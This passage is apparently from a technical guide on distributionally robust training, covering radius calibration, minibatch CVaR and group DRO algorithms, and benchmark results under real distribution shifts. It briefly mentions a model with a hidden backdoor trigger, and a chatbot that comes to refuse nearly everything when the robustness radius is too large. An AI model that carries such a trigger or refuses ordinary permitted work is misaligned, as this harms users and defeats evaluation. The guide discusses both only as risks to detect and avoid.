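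### Why rare losses need a different calibration

A radius that seems modest for common losses can be very large for rare ones. Suppose the loss exceeds x with probability x^(−3) for x above 1, and an adversary can move losses by an average distance of at most δ = 0.1. The adversary can increase CVaR at tail fraction α by adding δ/α to each loss in the worst fraction α and leaving the rest unchanged. The average distance moved is then exactly δ, and CVaR rises by δ/α.

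| Tail fraction α | CVaR under P | Worst-case CVaR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 15 | 115 | 7.7 |
| 0.001% | 70 | 10,070 | 145 |

At the smallest tail fraction, the worst case consists almost entirely of the allowance for shift and contains hardly any information about the system.

Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, proves that this is a general problem. As α approaches zero, the worst case over a Wasserstein ball grows like a higher power of the original CVaR if the tail is heavy, and faster than any power of it if the tail is light. The problem is milder for chi-squared and similar f-divergence balls, where the worst case still grows at least like a higher power for heavy tails but exceeds the original by at least a constant factor for light tails. Under the chi-squared formula for failure rates,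 a radius of 0.1 can raise a failure probability of one in a million to one in 3,200.

Deo's remedy uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that extrapolates from moderately rare events to very rare ones. The designer estimates how quickly the tail falls at a level with enough data, then extrapolates the tail to the level of interest. The resulting distribution becomes the centre of an f-divergence ball. Because the chosen f grows faster than any polynomial, the ball excludes distributions with heavier tails than the centre. For light tails, the ratio of the worst case to the true CVaR then approaches 1. For heavy tails, only the ratio of their logarithms approaches 1, so the worst case can still differ from the true CVaR by a sizeable factor. Deo reports that, on simulated data, Danish fire-insurance losses and stock-market factors, the worst cases were much less conservative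 than those of standard balls and did not understate the risk.

This would work for AI failures only if the rarest failures are more extreme versions of common ones. That may be true of a forecasting system whose errors vary in size. It is unlikely to be true of a model with a hidden trigger, because the harmless errors in the data don't show what the trigger does. For such a model, ruling out heavier tails excludes the distributions that matter. An inflated worst-case estimate is unhelpful, but less dangerous than a precise one extrapolated from the wrong kind of error.

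### Signs that the radius is wrong

When the radius is too small, the robust system is almost the same as the one from ordinary training, and the worst-case loss is barely above the average. The clearest sign of too small a radius is that losses in new periods or domains exceed the worst case more often than the stated confidence allows. Measured drift that is regularly larger than the radius is also a sign, even before losses rise.

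When the radius is too large, the worst-case distribution puts most of its weight on a few examples. The effective number of examples, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, measures this concentration. For n examples at the edge of a chi-squared ball of radius ρ, it is n/(1 + ρ), so 10,000 examples count as about 9,100 at a radius of 0.1 but only 100 at a radius of 99. If the heavily weighted examples are mislabelled or meaningless, the model mostly learns to fit errors in the data. Another sign that the radius is too large is that the loss rises on ordinary inputs without falling on any held-out domain. A chatbot may also start to refuse nearly everything if a refusal is the only response whose loss is never high.

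No single radius is certain to be right, so it is better to report the worst case as a curve over a range of radii. For the chatbot with a 2 percent failure rate, the chi-squared worst case is 3.4 percent at a radius of 0.01, 6.4 percent at 0.1 and 16 percent at 1. A reader who expects a larger shift than the developer does can then use the value at a larger radius.

### Shifts without precedent

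Critics can object that no data justify a radius for a shift that has never happened. The same training data could be followed by a small shift or a large one. Any rule that computes the radius from the data gives the same radius in both cases, so the radius is too small in one or too large in the other. Citing work by Sutter and co-authors, Li and colleagues likewise accept that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible, so they assume some knowledge of the shift's size or direction.

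Ordinary training has the same problem, since it amounts to choosing a radius of zero, but that doesn't help anyone choose a positive radius. A ball can still be useful without containing the new distribution. In Li and colleagues' bound, a radius that covers part of the distance reduces the effect of the shift, and the system benefits as long as the penalty for robustness is smaller than the reduction. This is a reason to train with a positive radius, but if the ball doesn't contain the new distribution, the worst-case loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the loss under that distribution.

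Developers can also restrict deployment to make the shift more likely to stay within the radius. They might cap the share of traffic from any one customer, send unusual inputs to a person, or withdraw the system when measured drift exceeds the radius. These controls work better for slow changes that the chosen distance can detect than for sudden ones. They justify the radius better than past data alone, because the operator can partly enforce it. Without them, developers can claim only that the expected loss stays below the stated level if the shift is no larger than the stated radius.

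## Training a neural network on these objectives

Once a developer has chosen an ambiguity set and a radius, training has to find the worst distribution in the set again each time the parameters θ change. Finding it exactly would require computing the loss on every training example at every step. Neural networks are usually trained on minibatches, small random samples of the training data, so practical methods look for the worst example weights within each minibatch or carry example weights over from one minibatch to the next. Both approaches only reweight the data, unlike training over a Wasserstein ball, which perturbs the examples themselves.

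### The worst weights in a minibatch

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analysed the simplest procedure for CVaR and chi-squared balls. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw n examples at random and compute their losses.
2. Find the weights that give the highest weighted loss, within the ambiguity set around this minibatch.
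3. Hold those weights fixed and compute the gradient of the weighted loss.
4. Update θ with any ordinary optimiser.

For CVaR, step 2 only requires sorting. Each of the αn highest losses gets a weight of 1/(αn), and if αn isn't a whole number, the next example gets what is left over. If αn is below 1, the highest loss gets all the weight. For a chi-squared ball, the weight of example i is proportional to max(ℓᵢ − η, 0), and a quick numerical search finds the threshold η at which n times the sum of the squared weights equals 1 + ρ. With four examples, the weights might look like this:

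| Loss | Ordinary training | CVaR, α = 50% | Chi-squared, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| 0 | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 66% |
| Weighted loss | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The search takes almost no time compared with running the network. But the minibatch estimate is biased, because the worst part of a small sample usually has lower losses than the worst part of the whole distribution. With a minibatch of one example, that example gets all the weight and the method is the same as ordinary training. The bias is always downward because, in the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, each minibatch gets the threshold t that minimises its own sum, and the average of these separate minima can't exceed the minimum for one threshold shared by all the data.

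System A has a loss of 50 on 1 percent of inputs and a loss of 1 on another 9 percent. The table gives the average CVaR of a random minibatch for this system, to show how large the bias can be.

| Minibatch size | α = 5% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10.8 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 44 |
| All the data | 10.8 | 50 |

The bias for CVaR depends mainly on αn, the number of tail examples in the minibatch. Levy and colleagues prove that this bias is at most of the order of the largest possible loss divided by √(αn), so halving the bound requires a minibatch four times as large. For a chi-squared ball of radius ρ, the bound is of the order of the largest possible loss times √((1 + ρ)(log n)/n). With pass/fail losses, the bias can come close to both bounds. When losses vary smoothly around the tail threshold, the bias shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n.

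A biased objective can still lead to nearly the right parameters. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and a set of 60,000 handwritten digits mixed with 600 typed ones. The bias was large at small minibatch sizes, as the theory predicts, yet most sizes above about ten examples led to solutions close to the best. They suggest that the bias may be nearly the same for all θ, and so would hardly move the minimum. On the digits with α = 2 percent, minibatches of 50, with one tail example each, came within 2 percent of the best CVaR after 189 passes through the data, compared with 115 for minibatches of 500. With the chi-squared ball, minibatches of 50 never got that close. The losses were convex in θ, so a deep network may need more tail examples per minibatch.

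### Reducing the bias and the noise

The most direct way to reduce the bias is to use a larger minibatch. A developer short of memory can compute the losses on a large minibatch without gradients, then compute gradients only for the examples with positive weight. For chi-squared objectives, the developer can also replace the fixed radius ρ with a penalty on the divergence, weighted by λ, which makes the bound on the bias shrink as 1/n, where n is the minibatch size. The developer can tune λ on validation data, as with ρ.

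Training θ and t jointly on the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula avoids the bias for CVaR altogether, because the formula is an ordinary average, but the gradients are noisy. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi et al., 2019) points out that only a fraction α of the examples lie above the threshold and contribute a gradient, which the formula multiplies by 1/α. At α = 1 percent, a minibatch of 100 has one such example on average, with its gradient multiplied by 100, and about 37 percent of minibatches have none.

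Curi and colleagues therefore change which examples the network sees. Their method, Ada-CVaR, starts by sampling all N training examples equally often and then repeats three steps:

1. Draw an example according to the current sampling probabilities, none of which may exceed 1/(αN).
2. Take an ordinary gradient step on that example, without any multiplier.
3. Raise the example's sampling weight exponentially with its loss, dividing the loss by the sampling probability so that rarely drawn examples don't fall behind.

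Training begins close to the average objective and moves gradually towards CVaR. The method must store a weight for each training example, and its worst-case guarantee gets weaker as the dataset grows. Levy and colleagues tested a related method and found it faster than the minibatch method on the digits, slower on ImageNet, and harder to tune. When the step size for the weights was too large, training usually settled on a poor solution instead of visibly failing.

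Another remedy, multilevel Monte Carlo, mixes many small draws with occasional large ones. To compute a correction from each draw, the method takes the gradient on the whole draw, subtracts the average gradient on its two halves, and divides the difference by the probability of drawing that size. On average the result equals the gradient from the largest draw, with much less computation. In theory the method is close to optimal for CVaR, but in the experiments its extra noise made it slower than plain minibatches of a well-chosen size. Plain minibatches therefore seem the sensible default unless α is so small that few of them contain a tail example.

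### Group DRO

If the training data have group labels, a developer can reweight whole groups, as Hu and colleagues proposed. When the ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups, the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest average loss, so group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced the usual training algorithm. It starts with equal group weights and repeats four steps:

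1. Compute the average loss of each group on new examples.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(ν × its loss), where ν is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update θ to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.

Suppose a chatbot's training queries are in English, Spanish and Swahili. With ν = 1, which is large enough to make the changes easy to see, two rounds could go as follows.

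| | English | Spanish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Loss in round 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Weight × exp(loss) | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 |
| Weight after rescaling | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Loss in round 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Weight × exp(loss) | 0.22 | 0.37 | 1.66 |
| Weight after rescaling | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.74 |

Swahili gains weight in round 2 even though its loss has fallen, because it still has the highest loss. Each group's weight depends on its total loss over all rounds so far, so the weights are steadier than they would be if each round trained only on the currently worst group, but they are also slower to reverse. If the Swahili loss dropped to 0.2 while the English loss rose to 0.6, the two weights would take five more rounds to become equal.

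Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the algorithm's error falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The algorithm added less than 5 percent to their training time.

### Networks that fit all their training data

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks where a shortcut works for most of the data but fails for a small group:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the kind of bird 95 percent of the time, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land.
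- CelebA has 162,770 celebrity photographs in which the network must recognise blond hair. Its smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, and the smallest group is 1,521 pairs where the second sentence contains such a word but does follow from the first.

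They fine-tuned ResNet50, an image network, on the first two datasets and BERT, a language network, on MultiNLI. In the table, "strong penalty" means that the penalty on large parameters was 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual strength, and "early stopping" means that training stopped after one pass through the data for images and three for text. Each pair of test accuracies lists ordinary training first and group DRO second.

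| Dataset | Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 97.3 / 97.4 | 60.0 / 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 95.7 / 96.6 | 21.3 / 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 93.8 / 93.2 | 6.7 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | standard | 94.8 / 94.7 | 41.1 / 41.1 |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 95.8 / 93.5 | 37.8 / 86.7 |
| CelebA | early stopping | 94.6 / 91.8 | 25.0 / 88.3 |
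| MultiNLI | standard | 82.5 / 82.0 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 82.8 / 81.4 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO had almost no benefit on CelebA and MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it does no better than ordinary training under these settings, although it gained 17 points on Waterbirds in their own experiments. A stronger penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, so the gain there came from early stopping alone.

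With standard settings, both methods classified at least 99 percent of the training examples correctly even in the worst group. If every training loss is below 0.001, the weighted loss is also below 0.001 whatever the weights, so choosing the worst-case weights makes almost no difference. The failures on CelebA's blond men occur only on new photographs, so reweighting the training set cannot reveal them. Regularisation, such as a strong penalty or early stopping, prevents the network from fitting every training example, and the objective then determines where it makes errors. Under ordinary training, the errors fall in the small group, which is why worst-group accuracy drops as low as 6.7 percent.

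The early-stopped networks are a weak baseline for this reason. A fairer comparison tuned each method's penalty and stopping time on validation data and included ordinary training that samples every group equally often.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

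On the two image datasets, equal sampling achieves most of the gain in worst-group accuracy, so it is worth trying before group DRO. Equal sampling fails on MultiNLI, apparently because it overemphasises a rare group at the expense of others. The tuning relied on group labels in the validation set, and the Waterbirds validation set contained many more images from the rare groups than a random split would. With only a handful of rare validation examples, the choice of penalty would be much noisier.

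Small groups have a larger gap between training and test performance than large ones. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is the number of examples in the group. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so training concentrates more on the small group. With a strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 percent but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

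#### The theory of generalised reweighting

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that, under certain conditions, all methods that assign weights to the training examples at each step and reduce the weighted loss arrive at the same model. These methods include ordinary training, CVaR, chi-squared DRO and group DRO.

The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared error. Suppose the prediction is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and the only training example has x = (1, 1) and a label of 2. Every gradient step moves θ along the direction (1, 1), and the weight on the example changes only the size of the step. Starting from (0, 0), training always ends at (1, 1). The parameters (2, 0) fit the example equally well, but no weighting of the example leads there. With n linearly independent examples and more than n parameters, θ can only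 move within the n-dimensional space that the inputs span, which contains exactly one point that fits all the examples.

A linear model trained with squared error reaches the same solution as ordinary training, whatever the example weights, as long as the inputs are linearly independent and the training errors go to zero. Zhai and colleagues prove that the errors go to zero if the learning rate is small and each example's weight settles at a positive value. They extend the result to very wide, fully connected networks, which behave much like linear models during training. With the logistic loss, linear models of this kind converge to the classifier with the largest margin, again whatever the weights. If a wide network is trained with a weak penalty on large parameters and its training error still falls below ε, its outputs differ from those of ordinary training by at most the order of √ε.

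The networks that developers use meet these conditions only approximately, and the theory excludes early stopping. It also has little bearing on models that can't reach zero training loss, and Sagawa and colleagues give generative models as an example. Developers can therefore check the training loss in each group. If it is close to zero in every group, reweighting the training examples is unlikely to help much. More data, a better pretrained starting point, or a loss function that requires larger margins for small groups can still help.

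### Training without group labels

Group labels are often missing, because nobody collected them or because nobody knows which groups matter. Hashimoto and co-authors addressed this case in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), which judges a model by the loss of its worst-off group. They minimise the worst case over a chi-squared ball large enough to contain every group above a given size. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

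1. For a fixed threshold η, train the network on the loss max(ℓ − η, 0)².
2. Search for the η that gives the lowest value of √(1 + ρ) · √(E[max(ℓ − η, 0)²]) + η, which is the worst-case loss once η is at its best value.

The developer only has to supply the share α of the smallest group that needs protection. A group with this share has a chi-squared divergence of 1/α − 1 from the full population, so a radius of 9 is enough to cover a 10 percent group. Some papers use (1/α − 1)² instead, which gives 81 and makes training more conservative than necessary.

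The method assumes that high losses point to neglected groups, but they may come from wrong labels or unanswerable questions. As with CVaR, the bound on a group's loss can be very loose. Most developers also still need some group labels to choose the radius. Levy and colleagues trained without them but tuned on a validation set that had them. If approximate labels are available, group DRO may be better. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent with the correct groups and 37.8 percent with ordinary training.

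### Mislabelled examples

If 2 percent of the training labels are wrong and the network fits everything else well, wrong labels make up 40 percent of the worst 5 percent of examples. Much of CVaR training then goes toward fitting wrong labels. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records for predicting reoffending, with 5,049 training examples. CVaR and chi-squared training both produced lower accuracy than ordinary training, on average and in the worst demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training.

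The experimenters then removed the 1,000 examples on which an ordinary network had the highest loss, in five rounds of 200. After this, robust training became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20 percent of the remaining labels, robust training again performed much worse, while ordinary training hardly changed. The label flipping is more convincing evidence that wrong labels harm robust training, because removing a fifth of the data by loss probably also removed examples that were difficult but correctly labeled.

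To limit the effect of bad examples, DORO discards the fraction ε of each minibatch with the highest losses, then computes the worst-case weights on the rest. The developer has to choose ε at least as large as the true share of bad examples. On COMPAS, DORO improved both accuracy and stability. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) objects that the algorithm has no guarantee of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

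A more serious objection for safety work is that robust statistics in general can hide severe failures by discarding them as outliers. If DORO discards the worst 1 percent of system A's responses, the severe failure disappears and CVaR at 5 percent falls from 10.8 to 1. People should therefore check the highest-loss examples before discarding them.

### What to log during training

A falling training loss is not enough to show that robust training is working. In the COMPAS experiment, the robust loss fell steadily on both the training and test sets while accuracy fluctuated. The following records help diagnose common problems.

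| Problem | What to log | Warning sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels absorb the weight | the highest-weighted examples in each pass, with their labels | the same faulty examples keep returning | correct or remove them after review |
| Few examples carry the gradient | effective number of examples per minibatch, size of the gradient | an effective number near 1, sudden spikes | larger minibatches, larger α or smaller ρ |
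| Average performance falls | average and worst-group loss on held-out data | the average worsens without a gain in the worst group | smaller ρ, or a mixture with the average loss |
| Group weights oscillate | the weight and loss of every group | weights swing between groups while losses stay high | smaller ν, more examples per group |
| The network memorises small groups | training and held-out loss for every group | training loss near zero, held-out loss high | stronger penalty, earlier stopping |

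Average performance normally drops somewhat. On ImageNet, Levy and colleagues raised accuracy on the ten worst classes by about 4 points and lowered average accuracy by about 1 point. On the digits, the loss on the worst subgroup fell by 17.5 to 27 percent with almost no effect on the average. A developer should decide beforehand how large a drop in average performance is acceptable, since a long search over settings will usually find one that looks good on the worst group by chance.

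Group weights often oscillate because of sampling rather than the step size. A random minibatch of 128 CelebA images contains one blond man on average, and a third of minibatches contain none, so the measured loss for that group is mostly noise. Drawing the same number of examples from every group gives a steadier estimate.

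## Measured results under real distribution shifts

Robust training guarantees cover only the distributions in the ambiguity set, and real shifts, such as data from another country, a later year or a new style of image, may fall outside it. In several large benchmarks of such shifts, robust training usually did about as well as ERM or slightly worse when experimenters tuned both with similar care.

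### Pictures in an unfamiliar style

In domain generalization, researchers train a model on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and test it on a domain it has never seen, such as sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight other methods on seven image datasets, including group DRO with the training domains as groups. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn and gave every method 20 random choices of hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a developer fixes before training. They repeated the study twice, for a total of 45,900 networks.

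They also compared three kinds of validation data for choosing among the 20 settings. The table gives the average accuracy on the hidden domains.

| Validation data | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 61.8% |
| Examples from the hidden domain itself | 68.9% | 68.4% |

The last row is only a reference point, because a developer wouldn't normally have labelled data from the new domain. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point with any kind of validation data.

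Three quarters of the gap in the first row comes from a single dataset, DomainNet, where ERM scored 41.2 percent and group DRO 33.7. On the other six datasets, ERM averaged 71.3 percent and group DRO 70.9. One possible reason is that group DRO keeps adding weight to the domain with the highest loss, even if its images are so difficult that more training on them barely helps. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) gives later averages for five of the datasets, 63.3 percent for ERM and 60.9 for group DRO, again with the largest gap on DomainNet. The paper's own method, a tail objective over domains, did better than ERM on average. But each dataset has only four or six domains, too few to measure a tail, and the paper warns that averages alone can mislead.

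These results count against the hope that protection against known domains carries over to new ones. They are consistent with the theory of group DRO, because its ambiguity set contains only mixtures of the training domains, and no mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons contains a sketch.

### Reading a table of graded shifts

Most benchmarks test each shift at one severity, including WILDS (Koh et al., 2021), a collection of shifts from real tasks. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) instead added random noise to handwritten digits at ten levels. The noise is artificial, but it does not come from an ambiguity set. They trained networks on clean and very lightly noisy digits and tested them at every level. For each method, they trained 20 networks with different settings and averaged the results of the three most accurate at level 4.

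| Network and method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ERM | 77.8 ± 2.8 | 47.7 ± 5.2 | 26.5 ± 5.0 |
| Small network, group DRO | 74.0 ± 1.7 | 50.3 ± 5.7 | 29.9 ± 8.4 |
| ResNet-50, ERM | 97.4 ± 0.3 | 84.0 ± 5.5 | 54.8 ± 14.6 |
| ResNet-50, group DRO | 82.4 ± 9.0 | 53.1 ± 17.7 | 30.5 ± 10.4 |

In the small network, the two methods stay within four points of each other. ERM leads at level 4 and group DRO at levels 5 and 6, but group DRO's leads are smaller than the uncertainty, so these results don't show that either method is better. In ResNet-50, which has nearly 70 times as many parameters, ERM leads by 15, 31 and 24 points. Testing only the small network would therefore have missed how much the choice of method matters in ResNet-50.

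The paper also lists relative drops in accuracy, which can exaggerate differences in robustness. Between levels 4 and 6, the small network lost 66 percent of its accuracy with ERM and 60 percent with group DRO. Part of this difference arises because group DRO started with lower accuracy, and at level 6 it was ahead by only 3.4 points.

Other methods' results also depend on the network. With the small network, Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, had the highest accuracy at level 6 of the nine methods in the table, at 69.2 percent. With ResNet-50 it reached only 26.6 percent, about half of ERM's figure. Group DRO had only two groups, clean and lightly noisy digits, so its ambiguity set contained none of the noise in the table.

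Training on examples of a strong shift does not always protect a model against milder ones, whereas a larger uncertainty ball in DRO always includes the smaller shifts. In some of the tasks that Li, Hong and colleagues studied, this training protected against every milder shift, while in others it had little effect or reduced accuracy under milder shifts. An evaluator should therefore test several severities, including mild ones.

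### Tabular data from other places and years

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built the WhyShift benchmark from US census records and traffic data. They trained models on data from one place or period (the source) and tested them on data from another (the target). For every source-target pair, they tried 200 settings of each of 22 methods and chose the settings by accuracy on held-out source data. Five of the methods were forms of DRO: CVaR, DRO with a chi-squared ball, versions of these two that discard outliers, and group DRO.

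They distinguish two kinds of shift. In an X-shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same, as when a model trained on young workers is applied to older ones. In a Y|X-shift, that relation changes, so the same input can lead to a different label. To separate the two, they reweight the source and target samples towards inputs that are common in both. Suppose a model's error is 20 percent in the source and 31 percent in the target. On the shared inputs, it might be 22 percent with source labels and 29 percent with target labels. The change in the relation between input and label then accounts for 7 of the 11 points of added error, and the change in the mix of inputs accounts for the other 4.

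The next table shows the seven shifts they examined most closely. The drops are for XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees that usually does well on tabular data. The last column is their summary of how the DRO methods compared with the others on the target data.

| Task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy | Share due to Y\|X-shift | DRO methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | behind |
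| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | competitive |
| Taxi journey time | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | competitive |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | behind |
| Accident severity | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | behind |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | behind |
| Income | younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | competitive |

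The last shift was constructed by resampling because purely natural X-shifts were hard to find. Of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the paper attributes at least 80 percent mainly to Y|X-shifts (another passage gives 87.2 percent). The DRO methods did well on some shifts of each kind and badly on others, so the type of shift alone doesn't predict when they will help.

The DRO methods in this comparison used a neural network, while the balancing and fairness methods used XGBoost, so some of DRO's deficit may come from the network. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) address this in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, an extended version of the study last revised in August 2025. It covers 8 datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods still did no better than ordinary ones, and model type and hyperparameter tuning affected performance more than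 the ambiguity set or its radius. The extended version strengthens the first study, but it isn't an independent replication because it comes from the same research group.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports similar results on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, listing the best accuracy each method reached. On predicting unemployment, an ordinary neural network scored 96.0 percent after the shift, DRO 96.1 and group DRO 95.8. Treating the two labels as groups reduced accuracy after the shift to 92.6 percent. On predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the network and DRO both fell from 98.8 to 92.5 percent, so DRO did not reduce the loss. These figures are averages and could hide gains for a small group.

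### Why the gains are small

#### A changed relation between input and label

Suppose 70 percent of people with a certain job, education and working week earn more than 50,000 dollars in one region, but only 30 percent do in another. A model that uses only those three features has to treat them all alike. If it predicts a high income, it is wrong for 30 percent of them in the first region and 70 percent in the second. If it predicts a low income, the error rates are reversed. Guessing at random with equal odds gives an expected error of 50 percent in both regions, and no training objective can guarantee a lower error in both.

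Adding a feature to the data can reduce the accuracy lost under a distribution shift. In the shift from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues suspected that language affected earnings, because most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When they added each person's English proficiency, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points.

X-shifts leave less room for improvement than one might expect. The theorem by Hu and colleagues suggests that a flexible model with plenty of data on all the relevant inputs can learn the best answers with ERM, so reweighting adds little.

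*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 7,650 pairs from three tabular datasets and also found Y|X-shifts more common, whereas X-shifts dominate in image data. Liu and colleagues expect language to resemble images, because the text usually contains the information a model needs. That seems less certain for safety, because the same question about medicine doses may be harmless from a nurse and dangerous from someone in crisis, and the text may not reveal who is asking.

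#### The wrong worst case

The worst distribution in a ball may be very different from the real target distribution. Namkoong, a co-author of WhyShift, describes a direct test in the slides of a talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*. He and his colleagues computed the worst distribution in a KL ball and trained tree-based models on it. The lowest accuracy across 50 target states rose, but overall accuracy in those states fell substantially. In other tests, even the accuracy in the worst state didn't improve reliably.

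In a simulation by Li, Mao and colleagues, DRO's advantage over ERM depended on the direction and size of the distribution shift. A shop has limited room for two products, and each unit it runs out of costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second, so DRO stocks more of the second product than ERM does. If demand rises mainly for the second product, DRO has lower costs, but if it rises mainly for the first, the extra stock can be a disadvantage. Over 500 random directions of shift, DRO's overall advantage grew with the size of the shift, although it didn't do better in every direction. The researchers set the radius to the exact size of the shift, which a developer wouldn't know. They also note that real shifts often don't follow the worst-case direction.

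One response is to keep implausible distributions out of the set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) argues that Wasserstein sets can include many invalid distributions and so make the solution too cautious, and that sets should include new inputs but stay consistent with the original data. Namkoong and his colleagues tried the simpler restriction of letting only selected features shift, and found that performance varied a lot depending on which features they chose.

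#### The wrong validation data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings. They support this with results on Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits in which the relation between image and label differs between domains. With validation data from the training domains, ERM and group DRO both scored 52.0 percent on the hidden domains. With validation data from the hidden domain, they scored 58.5 and 61.2 percent. Changing the validation data affected each method's score more than switching between the methods did.

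WhyShift gives similar evidence for California and Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues chose settings on Californian data using average accuracy, the gap between subgroups or worst-subgroup accuracy, and all three criteria gave much the same results. Validating on Puerto Rican data notably improved the DRO methods, but it also substantially improved tree ensembles, so the benefit isn't specific to robust training. A developer who has labelled target data can also train on some of it, which is a fairer baseline for DRO than ERM on source data alone.

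#### Pretraining

A pretrained network has learned from a large, varied dataset before the developer adapts it to a task, and that dataset may have included examples from the "new" domain. This could explain why ERM does so well on images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned ResNet-50 and got better results with ERM than any earlier paper had reported for the same datasets. They suspect that the larger network, altered copies of the training images and careful tuning all contributed, but they didn't measure each effect separately.

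Pretraining also has limits. Li, Hong and colleagues tested CLIP, a model pretrained on a huge collection of captioned images. It adapted very well to many new tasks, but under even a mild shift that was rare in its pretraining data, its accuracy could fall disproportionately compared with that of models trained from scratch. Further training on that kind of shift made it much more robust. Newer models have seen more varied data, so they may have fewer such gaps. Pretraining also can't explain the WhyShift results, because the WhyShift models were trained only on the tables.

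### Known and unknown groups

The most repeatable gains come when the developer knows which groups matter, has labels for them, and chooses settings by worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues achieved their large gains under these conditions, with the same groups in the training and test data. Namkoong likewise considers DRO useful in practice when a short description captures the shift, as with fairness across demographic groups.

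Group labels don't have this effect when they mark the wrong groups. In WhyShift's census tasks, group DRO used sex as the group, but the shift was usually between states. Improving predictions for the sex with the worse results in California may not improve them for anyone in Puerto Rico. The same problem affects the simple balancing methods that Idrissi et al. (2022) studied, which sample or weight classes or groups equally. In WhyShift, these methods showed no clear improvement over plain XGBoost.

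If the groups are unknown, a developer can still train with CVaR or a chi-squared ball, but has no worst-group accuracy by which to choose α or the radius. It is therefore usually worth trying to find the groups first. Liu and colleagues describe a way to do this with some labelled data from the target:

1. Train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and use it to give more weight to inputs that are common in both.
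2. Fit one prediction model to the source labels and another to the target labels.
3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts where the two models disagree.

For California and Puerto Rico, the tree singled out college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Adding 250 labelled examples from this group improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 random ones.

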